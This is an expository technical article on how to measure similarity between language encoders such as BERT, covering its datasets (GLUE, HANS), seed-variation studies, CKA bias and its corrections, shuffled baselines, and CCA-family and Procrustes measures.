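# Measuring similarity between language encoders: representation measures and downstream performance

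## What it means for two text encoders to be similar

A language encoder is a function that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Search engines, recommendation systems and text classifiers use these vectors instead of the words. Most encoders are neural networks, and two networks trained the same way on the same data can still differ in every weight. Measures of representation similarity compare the vectors that two encoders produce for the same texts and give a single score. Researchers use these scores to study how training shapes a network, to compare designs, and to guess whether one encoder could replace another.

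### From a text to a table of numbers

Much of this research examines BERT, a network that Google published in 2018. BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token from the previous layer's vectors, so a token's vector gradually comes to reflect its context. The common size, BERT-Base, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. To get one vector for a whole sentence, a user picks a layer and either averages its token vectors or takes the vector of one designated token.

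An encoder turns each text into a vector of length D. Stacking the vectors for N texts as rows gives a table with N rows and D columns, which is the encoder's representation of those texts. For example, BERT-Base represents a thousand film reviews as a 1,000 by 768 table. Another encoder run on the same reviews gives a table whose rows match BERT's. Much of the difficulty in comparing the two encoders arises because their columns don't match. Nothing in training ties column 40 of one encoder to column 40 of the other, and the two tables may not even have the same number of columns.

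Pretraining on a large body of text sets an encoder's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024), a theoretical study of when two encoders are similar, describes two common pretraining methods, neither of which needs human labels. Masked language modelling, used by BERT, hides some tokens and trains the network to predict them from the words on both sides. Autoregressive language modelling, used by chatbots, trains the network to predict each token from only the earlier ones.

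A task comes afterwards. Take sentiment classification, where a program must decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The simplest classifier on top of an encoder *h* computes

$$p(\text{label} \mid y) = \operatorname{softmax}(E\,h(y) + b)$$

Here *y* is the review, *h(y)* is its vector, *E* is a matrix with one row of weights per label, and *b* holds one offset per label. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. If *h* stays frozen and training sets only *E* and *b*, the classifier is a linear probe, which tests the existing encoder. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters inside *h*, which produces a new encoder. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) measured about 80% accuracy for a linear sentiment probe on BERT-Base's last layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

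### Three questions behind one score

People interpret a similarity score of, say, 0.9 between two encoders in at least three different ways. They may take it to mean that the encoders hold the same information, so that whatever one encoder's representations record about a text, the other's record too. They may take it to mean that the encoders behave alike, so that classifiers built on them give the same outputs. Or they may take it to mean that the encoders share a mechanism, so that both networks get from input to output through the same internal causal steps.

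Two encoders can match in information, behaviour or mechanism and still differ in the other two. Shuffling the 768 columns of an encoder's output preserves its information, so a new probe will do as well as before, but a probe fitted to the old column order will output nonsense. Two encoders can also support equally accurate sentiment probes when only one of them encodes who directed the film, so they behave alike on sentiment but hold different information. Their mechanisms can differ too. One network might add up positive and negative words while another works out what each negation applies to, and the two would label most reviews identically but disagree on "not a dull moment in it".

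### Intrinsic and extrinsic similarity

Intrinsic similarity compares two encoders' representations without reference to any task. Extrinsic similarity compares how well the encoders perform, or what they predict, on downstream tasks such as sentiment classification. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* sets a demanding standard for extrinsic similarity, requiring a guarantee that the two encoders will perform similarly on any downstream task.

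Extrinsic similarity also depends on whether one compares overall accuracy or individual predictions. Two classifiers that are each right on 84% of examples could err on entirely different ones, and would then disagree on 32% of the test set. Equal accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence of similarity than agreement on individual examples.

Measuring performance on tasks is not enough to compare two encoders, because nobody has a list of all the tasks, and users will apply an encoder to problems its makers never tried. Labels also cost money, and every new task requires training new classifiers. An intrinsic score needs only some unlabelled texts, but it is hard to interpret if it has no link to any task. *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (2016) argues that without such a link, intrinsic evaluation of word vectors "has little value in itself". The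 goal is therefore a measure that is independent of tasks but still predicts performance on them.

Those two demands conflict. A measure that reacts to every difference between two tables will flag differences that no task uses, while one that ignores most differences will miss one that some task depends on. Ding and colleagues point out that popular measures already give conflicting results on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. Without an outside standard, there is no way to decide which measure to believe.

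### The precedent of word vectors

The same problem arose earlier with word vectors, which assign one fixed vector to each word, whatever sentence it occurs in. Researchers used to grade them by checking whether words that people rate as similar have vectors that lie close together. Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, compared six kinds of word vector. One kind, CBOW, came first on 10 of 14 intrinsic datasets and also first in sentiment classification. But in marking noun phrases, it scored below a kind with much weaker intrinsic scores and only just above random projections (93.93 against 93.90), which had come last on 13 of the 14 datasets. Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, built vectors from context windows of 1 to 30 words and ranked them by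 eight word-similarity benchmarks and by three tagging tasks. Six of the eight benchmarks correlated negatively with all three tasks. The paper's explanation is that most benchmarks give high marks to pairs that are merely related, such as rain and storm. Wide windows capture this topical link, which is a real property of the vectors, but tagging depends more on a word's grammatical function. SimLex-999, a benchmark that separates similarity from relatedness, correlated with the tasks at 0.85 to 1.00. This evidence is narrow, covering three similar tasks and nine sets of vectors that differ in one setting, and the benchmarks compare vectors with human ratings, not with another encoder's vectors.

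### The datasets: GLUE, SST-2, MNLI and HANS

Work on BERT-type encoders draws many of its tasks from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark assembled from nine existing English datasets. In SST-2, the sentiment task, the classifier labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In MNLI, a natural language inference task, the classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must output whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 such pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English.

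A classifier can do well on MNLI by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that support this shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. They wrote a test, HANS, to expose this shortcut and two narrower ones, which are accepting any unbroken stretch of the premise and accepting any complete grammatical unit of it. HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The shortcut being tested gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong answer in the other half. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a classifier that looks only at shared words will answer that it does.

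### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

The 100 models were nearly interchangeable on ordinary MNLI examples but diverged on HANS. On MNLI, pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average, whereas two models of that accuracy with independent errors would agree on about 72%. All 100 models got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

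| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, all cases where word overlap misleads | 5% | 55% |
| of these: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |
| of these: sentences with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% |
| of these: passive sentences | 0% | 4% |

Sampling noise can't explain this. With 1,000 examples per template, it gives each accuracy a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, while the standard deviation between runs on the swapped sentences was 17 points. On ordinary test sets, though, sampling noise can account for much of the spread between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT-Base on MRPC, a GLUE paraphrase task. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the paper estimates that this would fall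 to 0.21 with an unlimited test set. For BERT-Large the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so the differences between runs were mostly real.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the 100 models roughly as either "generalizing" models that use syntactic features or "heuristic" models that work much like a bag of words, ignoring word order. This description infers how the models work from how they behave, and these scores alone only weakly support it. The best run reached 55% on the misleading overlap cases, where guessing at random gives 50%, and every run failed on passives.

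The 100 models are a hard test case for similarity measures. They look nearly identical when compared by MNLI accuracy, or even by their individual MNLI answers. An intrinsic measure would have to predict which ones will fail on HANS from their vectors for ordinary texts.

### Twenty-five BERTs from scratch

All 100 models come from one pretraining run, and McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining would make them vary more. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 BERT-Base models that can be used to test this. They pretrained each one on a collection of books and the English Wikipedia, with different random starting weights and a different shuffle of the data. One run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU v2 chips, which helps explain why most earlier studies relied on a single released BERT.

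They also fine-tuned each model five times per task and counted how often two of the resulting classifiers gave the same answer. The agreement rates below come from Sellam and colleagues, and the training-set sizes from Wang and colleagues.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Training examples | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is the review sentence positive? | 67,000 | 97.1% | 95.6% |
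| MNLI | Does the premise entail or contradict the hypothesis, or neither? | 393,000 | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 364,000 | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| MRPC | Are two news sentences paraphrases? | 3,700 | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 91.5% | 89.7% |
| RTE | Does one text entail the other? | 2,500 | 74.3% | 73.0% |
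| HANS, shortcut misleads | Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | none (uses the MNLI models) | 88.3% | 81.9% |

A new pretraining seed lowers agreement by 1 to 3.5 points on the GLUE tasks and by 6.4 points on the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail. Accuracy on those HANS examples also varies by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. These results support the conjecture. On RTE, unlike the other tasks, even classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT agree on only 74% of examples, so randomness in fine-tuning matters far more there than the choice of encoder.

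### Encoders in use in 2026

BERT is no longer typical of the encoders people deploy. Its most direct descendant is ModernBERT, which Warner, Chaffin and colleagues trained on 2 trillion tokens (*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, 2024). ModernBERT still uses context from both directions, but it accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, whereas the MultiBERTs were trained on inputs of up to 512.

A bigger change is that many encoders are now built from large language models. *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (2026) describes how encoders such as NV-Embed are made by fine-tuning a text-generating model with contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) presents a small encoder that places text, images and audio in a shared space. Users can shorten its vectors to 256 numbers with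 little loss. Late-interaction encoders, such as those in *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), keep a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. *Linear-Time and Constant-Memory Text Embeddings Based on Recurrent Language Models* (2026) builds encoders from networks that read a text step by step, so memory use doesn't grow with the text's length.

Comparing such encoders is more complicated than comparing 25 BERTs. Their tables have different widths, and a late-interaction encoder fills many rows per text. The tasks have also changed. MTEB, the benchmark suite on which *EmbeddingGemma 2* reports its text results, covers ten types of task, including classification, clustering and retrieval. Retrieval commonly ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's, with no trained classifier to compensate for a stretched or skewed space. Two encoders can therefore support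 equally good sentiment probes but return different search results.

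## Choosing the texts, layers and preprocessing

To compare two encoders, a researcher builds a table of vectors from each one. This requires choosing which texts to run and how many, which layer to read, how to get one vector per text, and whether to centre and rescale the columns. Each choice can change the similarity score. Most work on these choices examines linear CKA (centered kernel alignment). For each encoder, linear CKA takes the dot product between every pair of texts' vectors, giving an *n* by *n* table that shows which of the *n* texts lie close together. It then scores how well these two tables agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for tables that match up to scale.

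### Texts that resemble each other

A similarity score compares two encoders on particular texts and may not hold for others. For vision models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the consistency of these scores across image datasets depended mainly on the models' training objectives. An average score can also hide differences within one dataset. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 language models, therefore groups its test problems by how many of the models solve them and computes a separate score for each group.

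Texts that resemble each other can also inflate similarity scores. Suppose half of the texts are football reports and half are recipes. Almost any encoder that reacts to words will group them by topic. Two encoders will then place most pairs of texts similarly close together or far apart and score high, even if they arrange the texts within each group quite differently.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed how strong this effect can be. They made two scrambled copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, each by adding heavy random noise to all the weights. On 20 images, the first layers of the scrambled networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a fine-tuned copy, which should be more alike, had a CKA of only 0.95.

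Their remedy is to subtract the input similarity before comparing. Let *K* be an encoder's table of dot products and *K⁰* the same table computed from the raw inputs. A regression finds the multiple of *K⁰* that best fits *K*:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij} K^0_{ij} K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} (K^0_{ij})^2}, \qquad dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0$$

CKA then compares the two remainders, after a small adjustment that turns each into a valid table of dot products. This lowered the score to 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the related ones, reversing the order of the two pairs.

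Cui and colleagues also tried the method on text. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on sentence similarity in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, expecting languages less like English to change the encoder more. The rank correlation with the languages' similarity to English was −0.36 for ordinary CKA and 0.92 for the deconfounded version. But they tested only four languages, and XLM-RoBERTa had already been pretrained on all of them, so it isn't obvious that Russian should have changed it most. On a more direct test, predicting differences in accuracy on corrupted images, deconfounding raised the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

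The correction can also remove similarity that the encoders really share. Pixels provide an obvious input similarity for images, but for text someone has to choose one, such as the share of words in common. If both encoders do organise texts by shared words, subtracting that similarity removes a real feature of both.

### Which layer and which vector

Two 12-layer encoders offer 144 pairs of layers to compare. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) averages CKA over all layer pairs as one of its two summaries. This average mixes sensible comparisons with odd ones, such as one encoder's first layer against the other's last. Many studies report the best-matching pair instead, but this inflates the score, because the highest of many chance values is higher than a typical one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić,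 2026) shows that the expected maximum over *M* layer pairs can exceed the chance average by an amount of order √(log *M*). In its simulations with unrelated random layers, the best-pair CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Deeper encoders can therefore look more alike just because there are more pairs to search.

The next choice is how to get one vector from many tokens. BERT's designated first token can attend to the whole text, so its vector can summarise it. In an autoregressive model the first token can attend only to itself, so the last token is the natural choice. Averaging over tokens works for both designs, but it gives a comma the same weight as a noun. Comparing BERT's first token with another model's average mixes differences in pooling with differences between encoders. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, runs its language tests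 on both single-token and averaged vectors. If the encoders are meant for a particular application, the safest choice is the layer and pooling that the application will use.

### Outlier dimensions

In many language models, a few coordinates take far larger values than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calls them rogue dimensions and reports them in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the other 767 average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

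These coordinates can dominate cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so Timkey and van Schijndel could calculate each coordinate's contribution. Over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average similarity in two of XLNet's layers. When they deleted the coordinate that contributed most in BERT's eleventh layer, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones, so the ranking of token pairs by similarity had almost completely changed.

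The models depend on these coordinates much less than the similarity scores do. Setting the coordinates to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT. The coordinates' values mostly track full stops and the first position in the input.

CKA subtracts each column's mean, which deals with a coordinate that is large but constant. It doesn't deal with one that varies a lot. Take two encoders with 768 independent columns, where one column has a standard deviation of 10 and the others have 1. Suppose the encoders agree perfectly on the large column and are unrelated on the other 767. A column's weight in linear CKA grows with the square of its variance, so even with unlimited texts the score is

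$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 767} \approx 0.93$$

Dividing each column by its standard deviation would bring this down to 1/768, or about 0.001.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four remedies by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs:

- Standardisation, which subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, worked best. It improved every layer except BERT's early ones.
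- Removing the mean and the seven strongest principal components generally helped, but left the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 performing poorly.
- Replacing values with their ranks helped in all layers, though often less than the two methods above.
- Subtracting the mean alone failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers also have very high variance.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) deletes the five highest-variance coordinates before computing CKA. Because it compares the same model's representations of clean and altered inputs, it can delete the same five coordinates from both sets. Comparing two different encoders would require a separate list of coordinates for each.

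Standardisation has drawbacks too. It gives a nearly constant column, which may hold only noise, the same weight as an informative one. It also depends on the coordinate axes, because rotating an encoder's space leaves ordinary CKA unchanged, but rotating it before standardising can change the score. If a search engine ranks documents by the cosine similarity of the raw vectors, the outliers affect its results, so a comparison that removes them does not describe the encoders as the search engine uses them.

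### How many texts

With too few texts, ordinary CKA gives high scores to encoders that have nothing in common. We can see why with two tables of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each with *n* rows (one per text) and *D* columns. In each table's matrix of dot products between rows, a diagonal entry compares a text with itself and is about *D*. An off-diagonal entry compares two different texts and has mean 0 and variance *D*.

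CKA multiplies the two tables of dot products entry by entry and adds up the results. The *n* diagonal products contribute about *nD²*. The off-diagonal products are positive as often as negative and cancel on average. CKA then divides by the size of the two tables, which is the same sum with each table multiplied by itself. There the off-diagonal entries don't cancel, because squares are positive, and they add roughly *n²D*. This gives

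$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nD^2}{nD^2 + n^2D} = \frac{D}{n + D}$$

Two unrelated encoders have a true similarity of zero, but their measured CKA approaches zero only when the texts far outnumber the columns. If two encoders are partly alike, with a true CKA of *s*, the measured score is about (*D* + *ns*)/(*D* + *n*), where *n* is the number of texts and *D* is the number of columns.

| Number of texts | Unrelated, 768 columns | Unrelated, 4,096 columns | True CKA of 0.5, 768 columns |
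|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 768 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 7,680 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The bias also distorts comparisons between encoders of different widths. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation that, for tables with *P₁* and *P₂* columns, simplifies to

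$$\sqrt{\frac{P_1}{n+1+P_1}\cdot\frac{P_2}{n+1+P_2}}$$

On 1,000 texts, this gives a chance score of 0.43 between two 768-column encoders and 0.59 between a 768-column and a 4,096-column encoder. A researcher looking for the best match to BERT would therefore tend to pick the wider encoder, even if neither candidate resembled BERT.

Real encoders usually have lower chance levels than these, because their columns are correlated and vary by different amounts. In the calculation, the width *D* then gives way to the participation ratio

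$$\gamma = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where *λᵢ* is the variance along the *i*-th principal component. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, use this ratio as a measure of how many dimensions a representation effectively occupies. The encoder with one large column in the earlier example has a participation ratio of about 70, so its chance score on 100 texts is about 0.4 instead of 0.88. An encoder's width is therefore not enough to determine its chance level.

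Small samples are still common. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a study of how to detect whether one language model derives from another, notes that the existing method REEF computes CKA on 200 samples, and that unrelated models can score high under such conditions. The bias may also explain part of the 0.99 score between the scrambled image networks, since that comparison used only 20 images.

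Measures based on neighbours are much less affected. One such measure finds each text's *k* nearest neighbours under each encoder and calculates the share that the two sets have in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that its chance level for *n* texts is *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the encoders' widths. For ten neighbours among 1,001 texts, that is 0.01.

### Debiased CKA

The derivation also points to a fix. The inflation comes from the diagonal, where each text meets itself, so debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out. It sets the diagonal of *K* to zero and then centres the remaining entries with slightly altered divisors:

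$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{\sum_l K_{il}}{n-2} - \frac{\sum_k K_{kj}}{n-2} + \frac{\sum_{k,l} K_{kl}}{(n-1)(n-2)} \quad (i \neq j)$$

With *L̃* as the corresponding table for the other encoder, the score is

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{debiased}} = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} \tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j} \tilde K_{ij}^2 \; \sum_{i\neq j} \tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, and unrelated encoders score close to zero.

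Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with recordings of human brain activity, using both ordinary and debiased CKA. When they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images, ordinary CKA hardly fell, while debiased CKA dropped to about zero. With the correct pairing, debiased CKA was positive for the early visual areas in brain scans (fMRI) but showed no alignment in magnetic recordings (MEG), even though ordinary CKA was high there.

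The estimate is still slightly biased. The sums in the formula are unbiased once divided by *n*(*n* − 3), meaning that their average over many random samples of texts equals the true value. But the formula then takes a square root and a ratio, which don't preserve unbiasedness.

### A distance that can be estimated without bias

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no correction can completely remove CKA's bias in the setting they study, where both the inputs and the coordinates are random samples. Neuroscientists work in this setting because their electrodes pick up only some of an animal's neurons.

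The proof uses a simple family of cases. Every coordinate of system A computes the same function of the input. Each coordinate of system B computes that function with probability *p*, and otherwise an unrelated one. The true CKA is then

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}}$$

The only information about *p* in the data is how many of B's sampled coordinates are of the first kind. That count follows a binomial distribution, so the average value of any estimator is a polynomial in *p*. The true CKA isn't a polynomial in *p*, so no estimator's average can equal it across any range of *p*. This argument doesn't cover cases where every coordinate can be read, as is usually possible when comparing two language encoders.

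Xiong and colleagues instead study the centered kernel distance, which avoids ratios and roots:

$$\text{CKD}^2 = H(X,X) + H(Y,Y) - 2H(X,Y)$$

Here *H(X,Y)* is an average over pairs of inputs. For each pair, it takes the centred dot product in each system, divides it by the number of coordinates, and multiplies the two results. Every *H* has an unbiased estimator. When all coordinates are available, it is the matching sum from debiased CKA divided by *n*(*n* − 3). Sums and differences of unbiased estimates are also unbiased. When the coordinates are a sample, *H(X,X)* and *H(Y,Y)* need a further correction that leaves out products of a coordinate with itself.

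They also bound the estimate's variance. For *M* inputs and *N_X* and *N_Y* sampled coordinates, let ε = 1/*M* + 1/*N_X* + 1/*N_Y*. Then

$$\text{Var}(\widehat{\text{CKD}}^2) \le C\,(\text{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2)$$

The estimate gets more precise as the two systems become more alike, and the rate doesn't worsen when the inputs are more complex. Increasing only the number of inputs or only the number of coordinates eventually stops helping, because the other term in ε doesn't shrink. The constant *C* depends on the fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their means, so outlier dimensions can make the bound very loose. The paper recommends resampling the data to get error bars. Its experiments cover artificial image networks and monkey brains, but not text.

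The distance has the practical disadvantage of depending on scale. Multiplying all of one encoder's vectors by two changes the distance, although it doesn't change which texts are close to which. The distance also has no fixed maximum, so a value of 3 is hard to interpret without other distances to compare it with.

### The shuffled baseline

A simpler check works for any measure and needs no formula for the bias. Shuffling the rows of one table breaks the link between the two encoders' vectors for each text but leaves everything else about the tables intact, including their widths and outliers. Whatever score remains is due to chance. Gröger and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

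1. Compute the score *s* with the texts correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table and recompute the score. Do this *K* times; their experiments use 200.
3. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as *s*, add one, and divide by *K* + 1. This is the p-value, and with 200 shuffles it can't go below 1/201.
4. Put the real score and the shuffled ones in order and find the threshold *τ* that marks the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of the 201 scores.
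5. Report the p-value together with the calibrated score, max(0, (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*)), for a measure whose maximum is 1.

If the encoders are unrelated, the calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5% of the time. Calibration also corrects intermediate scores. In the table above, two encoders with a true CKA of 0.5 score 0.75 on 768 texts, where unrelated encoders score 0.50 by chance. Rescaling gives (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5, the true value. In practice the result is slightly lower, because *τ* is slightly above the average shuffled score.

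Each round of shuffling must repeat the whole analysis. If a study reports the best of 144 layer pairs, each round must apply the same shuffle to all of one encoder's layers, recompute all 144 scores and keep the highest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) follows this rule. Gröger and colleagues found in simulations that calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best still inflates the result. Texts that come in groups, such as several sentences from one review, need restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping, because the p-value assumes that the texts are interchangeable.

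Beating the shuffled baseline shows only that two encoders respond to the same texts in related ways. Even two scrambled networks can beat it, because shuffling also destroys the agreement that comes from similarities among the inputs. To test whether training produced the agreement, one needs a baseline of random networks run on the same inputs. Cui and colleagues compared pairs of trained networks with such a baseline, built from 50 scrambled copies of ResNet-18. At the fourth of eight blocks of layers, either none or 28% of the trained pairs scored above the baseline with ordinary CKA, depending on the method of scrambling, and all of them did with deconfounded CKA. In the last two blocks, no pair scored above the baseline with either version, possibly because the paired networks had been trained on different image collections and differed there.

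## Choosing a similarity measure

Researchers have many similarity measures to choose from. *ReSi* compares 24 of them and remarks that researchers often proposed new ones ad hoc, without a thorough comparison with the old. The measures differ above all in their invariances, the changes to a table that leave the score the same. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, describe a hierarchy of changes, each including the one before:

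- shuffling the columns
- rotating or reflecting the space, which preserves every distance and angle between texts
- applying any invertible linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space
- applying any invertible affine map, which can also shift all the vectors together

Uniform scaling, which multiplies every entry by the same number, changes distances but preserves angles. Choosing a measure means deciding which changes like this it should ignore, and that depends on how people use the encoder. Rotation doesn't matter to someone who looks only at distances. But Klabunde and colleagues mention word vectors whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", and a rotation would make the axes lose that meaning.

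### Three small encoders

An example with four texts shows how far the measures can disagree. It uses three patterns, each of which gives one number to each text:

$$u_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\qquad u_2=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\qquad u_3=\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Suppose the patterns *u₁*, *u₂* and *u₃* represent topic (texts 1 and 2 are about football, 3 and 4 about cooking), sentiment and formality. Each has mean zero and length one, and no two are correlated. Encoder A has columns 10*u₁* and *u₂*, encoder B has 10*u₁* and *u₃*, and encoder C has *u₁* and 10*u₂*.

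| Text | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0.5) | (5, 0.5) | (0.5, 5) |
| 2 | (5, −0.5) | (5, −0.5) | (0.5, −5) |
| 3 | (−5, 0.5) | (−5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 5) |
| 4 | (−5, −0.5) | (−5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −5) |

Encoders A and B both encode topic strongly, but A also weakly encodes sentiment, while B weakly encodes formality. Encoder C encodes the same features as A, but sentiment strongly and topic weakly. Whether B or C is more similar to A depends on the measure.

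In the formulas below, *X* and *Y* are two encoders' tables for the same *n* texts, with centred columns, and ‖*X*‖ is the square root of the sum of *X*'s squared entries. A singular value decomposition splits any table into uncorrelated patterns, one per principal component, and the table's singular values are the strengths of these patterns. A has singular values 10 and 1, and their squares, 100 and 1, are proportional to the variance along each component.

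### Linear regression

The most direct comparison predicts one encoder's columns from the other's. If *Y* predicts *X*, the score is the share of *X*'s variance that the best linear prediction explains:

$$R^2(X \text{ from } Y) = 1-\frac{\min_W \|X-YW\|^2}{\|X\|^2} = \frac{\|Q_Y^\top X\|^2}{\|X\|^2}$$

The columns of *Q_Y* are uncorrelated, have length one, and span the same space as the columns of *Y*. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) gives the best weights in closed form as *W* = *Y*⁺*X*, where *Y*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *Y*.

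C predicts A perfectly, because C contains both of A's patterns and the weights can undo the difference in strength. B predicts A's topic column but not its sentiment column, so its score is 100/101, or about 0.99.

The direction of prediction affects the score. C perfectly predicts an encoder whose only column is *u₁*, but that encoder explains 1/101 of C's variance. Applying any invertible linear map to the predicting encoder leaves the score unchanged because the weights compensate for it, but stretching the predicted encoder changes which of its columns count most.

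### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats both encoders alike. It looks for a weighted sum of *X*'s columns and a weighted sum of *Y*'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible, and calls their correlation *ρ₁*. It then repeats the search among sums that don't correlate with the earlier ones, until it has used up the *p* columns of the narrower table. The correlations are also the singular values of *Q_X*ᵀ*Q_Y*, which gives them all in one step. Two averages are common:

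$$\bar\rho=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^p\rho_i,\qquad R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^p\rho_i^2=\frac{\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|^2}{p}$$

A and B both encode topic (*ρ₁* = 1), but sentiment and formality don't correlate (*ρ₂* = 0), so both averages are 0.5. A and C score 1 because each is a linear map of the other. Applying an invertible affine map to either encoder doesn't change these scores.

CCA gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones, and the lowest-variance directions of a real encoder may be mostly noise. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that small perturbations can change CCA when the variance of a representation matrix differs greatly between its strongest and weakest directions. Two variants of CCA are designed to fix this.

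SVCCA runs CCA on only the strongest principal components, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance. In A, topic accounts for 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA discards sentiment. A and B then score 1 while A and C score 0, the opposite of CCA's ranking. With a threshold of 99.5%, SVCCA keeps both columns and the scores return to 0.5 and 1.

PWCCA keeps every component but weights the correlations by how much each pattern contributes to *X*:

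$$\text{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|$$

Here *hᵢ* is the *i*-th weighted sum that CCA found for *X*, scaled to length one, and *xⱼ* is *X*'s *j*-th column. For A against B the weights are 10 and 1, so the score is 10/11, or 0.91. The score for A against C is still 1, because every correlation is 1. The weights come from *X* alone, so swapping the two encoders can change the score. Rotating *X* can change it too, because the absolute values depend on the choice of axes.

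### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections, and measures what remains after the best one. The version here first divides each table by its norm, so that ‖*X*‖ = ‖*Y*‖ = 1:

$$d^2=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|X-YQ\|^2=2-2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

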